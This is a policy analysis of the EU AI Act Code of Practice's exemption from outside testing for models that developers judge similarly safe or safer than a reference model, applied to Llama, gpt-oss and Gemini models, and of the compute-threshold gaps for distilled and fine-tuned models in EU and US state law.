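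Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, so it could be the reference model for Llama 3.2 1B without a report to the AI Office. Meta's uplift studies also gave no strong grounds to think the 405B's weapons or hacking risks were unacceptable. The 1B is so far behind on general benchmarks that no plausible safety margin would change the result. It would probably qualify as similarly safe or safer for CBRN weapons and hacking once Meta had run short tests in those fields. Those test scores are missing, and it is unclear whether the 1B's new training data contained hazardous material that the 405B's lacked. Manipulation is harder to judge, because the 405B did worse than a 70B model in Meta's phishing test and there is no such score for the 1B. A model that runs privately on a phone might also create a different risk scenario, such as mass-produced scams.

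OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b 26 days after the Code came out, so the 120b could be a reference for the 20b only if it had completed the full assessment and the AI Office had its report. OpenAI hasn't made clear publicly whether this happened, and may not have regarded the 120b as a systemic-risk model. The 20b's small lead on the AIME mathematics contest would be negligible and probably irrelevant. On fixing software, which matters more for hacking, the 20b trailed by less than one standard error. That satisfies the benchmark condition without a safety margin, but not with a margin of two standard errors.

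The known differences matter too. The 20b was much worse at putting developers' instructions ahead of users', and many more people have hardware that can run it. OpenAI could argue that the first difference doesn't matter because attackers can strip such safeguards from either model. The second is harder to dismiss, since Samwald and colleagues list release strategy and number of users among the sources of systemic risk. The 20b could plausibly qualify as similarly safe or safer on biology, but a fair decision on hacking would need its scores on hacking challenges.

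Google published a safety assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the public record doesn't show whether the AI Office had received a qualifying report when Gemini 3.5 Flash came out. Even if it had, Flash would probably fail the benchmark condition for hacking, because its lead over Pro on long software projects is far too large to count as a minor increase. Google's finding that Flash had no material gain relevant to severe risk resembles the Code's allowance for minor increases, but that allowance covers only small differences.

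Flash would have trouble passing the comparison for loss of control too, since that category includes models that improve other AI systems and Flash also led on machine-learning engineering. Google published no scores that would allow a comparison for CBRN weapons. Failing the comparison only means that the usual duties apply, including outside evaluation. It doesn't mean that Flash was unsafe or that Google broke the Code, and Google did test Flash's hacking ability directly.

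### The dispute over outside testing

The exemption came out of a dispute about whether developers must let outsiders test their models. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* (2025), an account of the second draft, reports that several companies called mandatory outside assessment too burdensome, infeasible and beyond what the Act required. Groups focused on long-term AI risk wanted it to be mandatory. The second draft used a decision tree that reserved external assessment before release for the remaining cases.

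The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told signatories to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample company policy based on that draft, let a developer omit some or all of the policy's processes for a slightly modified model if the reasons for accepting the original model's risk clearly applied to it too. The final Code waives far fewer duties.

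An industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that outside assessment should be optional for every model. It pointed out that the Act allows internal or external testing and that few experts can assess these risks. It would have encouraged outside assessment only if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the developer lacked the expertise, and qualified assessors were available. A company with enough expertise of its own would therefore never have been encouraged to seek it, even for a model more dangerous than any before it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, complained that the third draft had diluted the original safeguards, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment.

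The shortage of experts is the best argument for the final exemption. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If 200 models each needed outside testing for four risks, that would take 16,000 working days, or about 70 years for a single team. It would be wasteful to spend much of that time on models clearly weaker than ones already tested.

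The main objection is that developers have too much control. They choose the reference model, the benchmarks and the width of the safety margin, and if they conclude that their model qualifies, outsiders don't have to check the work. The exemption would be easier to trust if developers had to publish the comparison, but it also removes the requirement to publish a summary. Saving effort is a weak justification for this, because a page naming the reference model and listing both models' scores would be quick to write, and it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

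### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These include o3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so some potential reference models could lack a compliant assessment until then. The later deadline doesn't apply to gpt-oss, which came out three days after the rules took effect.

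These powers make a developer's decision easier to check. The Commission can now ask for the benchmark scores behind a comparison, or get access to both models and run the tests itself. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, can still make the same kind of comparison, but has to persuade the Commission that it satisfies the Act.

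### Fine-tuned and distilled models

EU law treats many variants as versions of one model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an updated version of the sample policy, quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle. A new chat version of the same base model would therefore not normally be a new model. But if the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines its safety case, the Code requires an updated assessment before the change reaches the market. The guidelines are less clear about a student model that starts from random weights and learns only from a teacher model's answers.

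Someone who modifies another provider's model takes on duties only for the modification. Under the guidelines, a modifier generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B on about 5 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the roughly 15 trillion used for the original Llama model. This compute test will miss most of the specialised and distilled models that outperformed larger ones in earlier examples, because their training used so little compute.

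US state laws have similar gaps. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later modifications. A fine-tuned frontier model therefore stays covered, but a small model trained separately usually isn't. If the small model is distilled from a larger one, the definition doesn't expressly count the larger model's training compute toward the small model's total.

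New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and the amended version appears to have no separate test for distilled models. Even the original test would have covered few of them. By the estimates used earlier for DeepSeek's distilled models, creating the examples and training even the 70B model cost less than $20,000.
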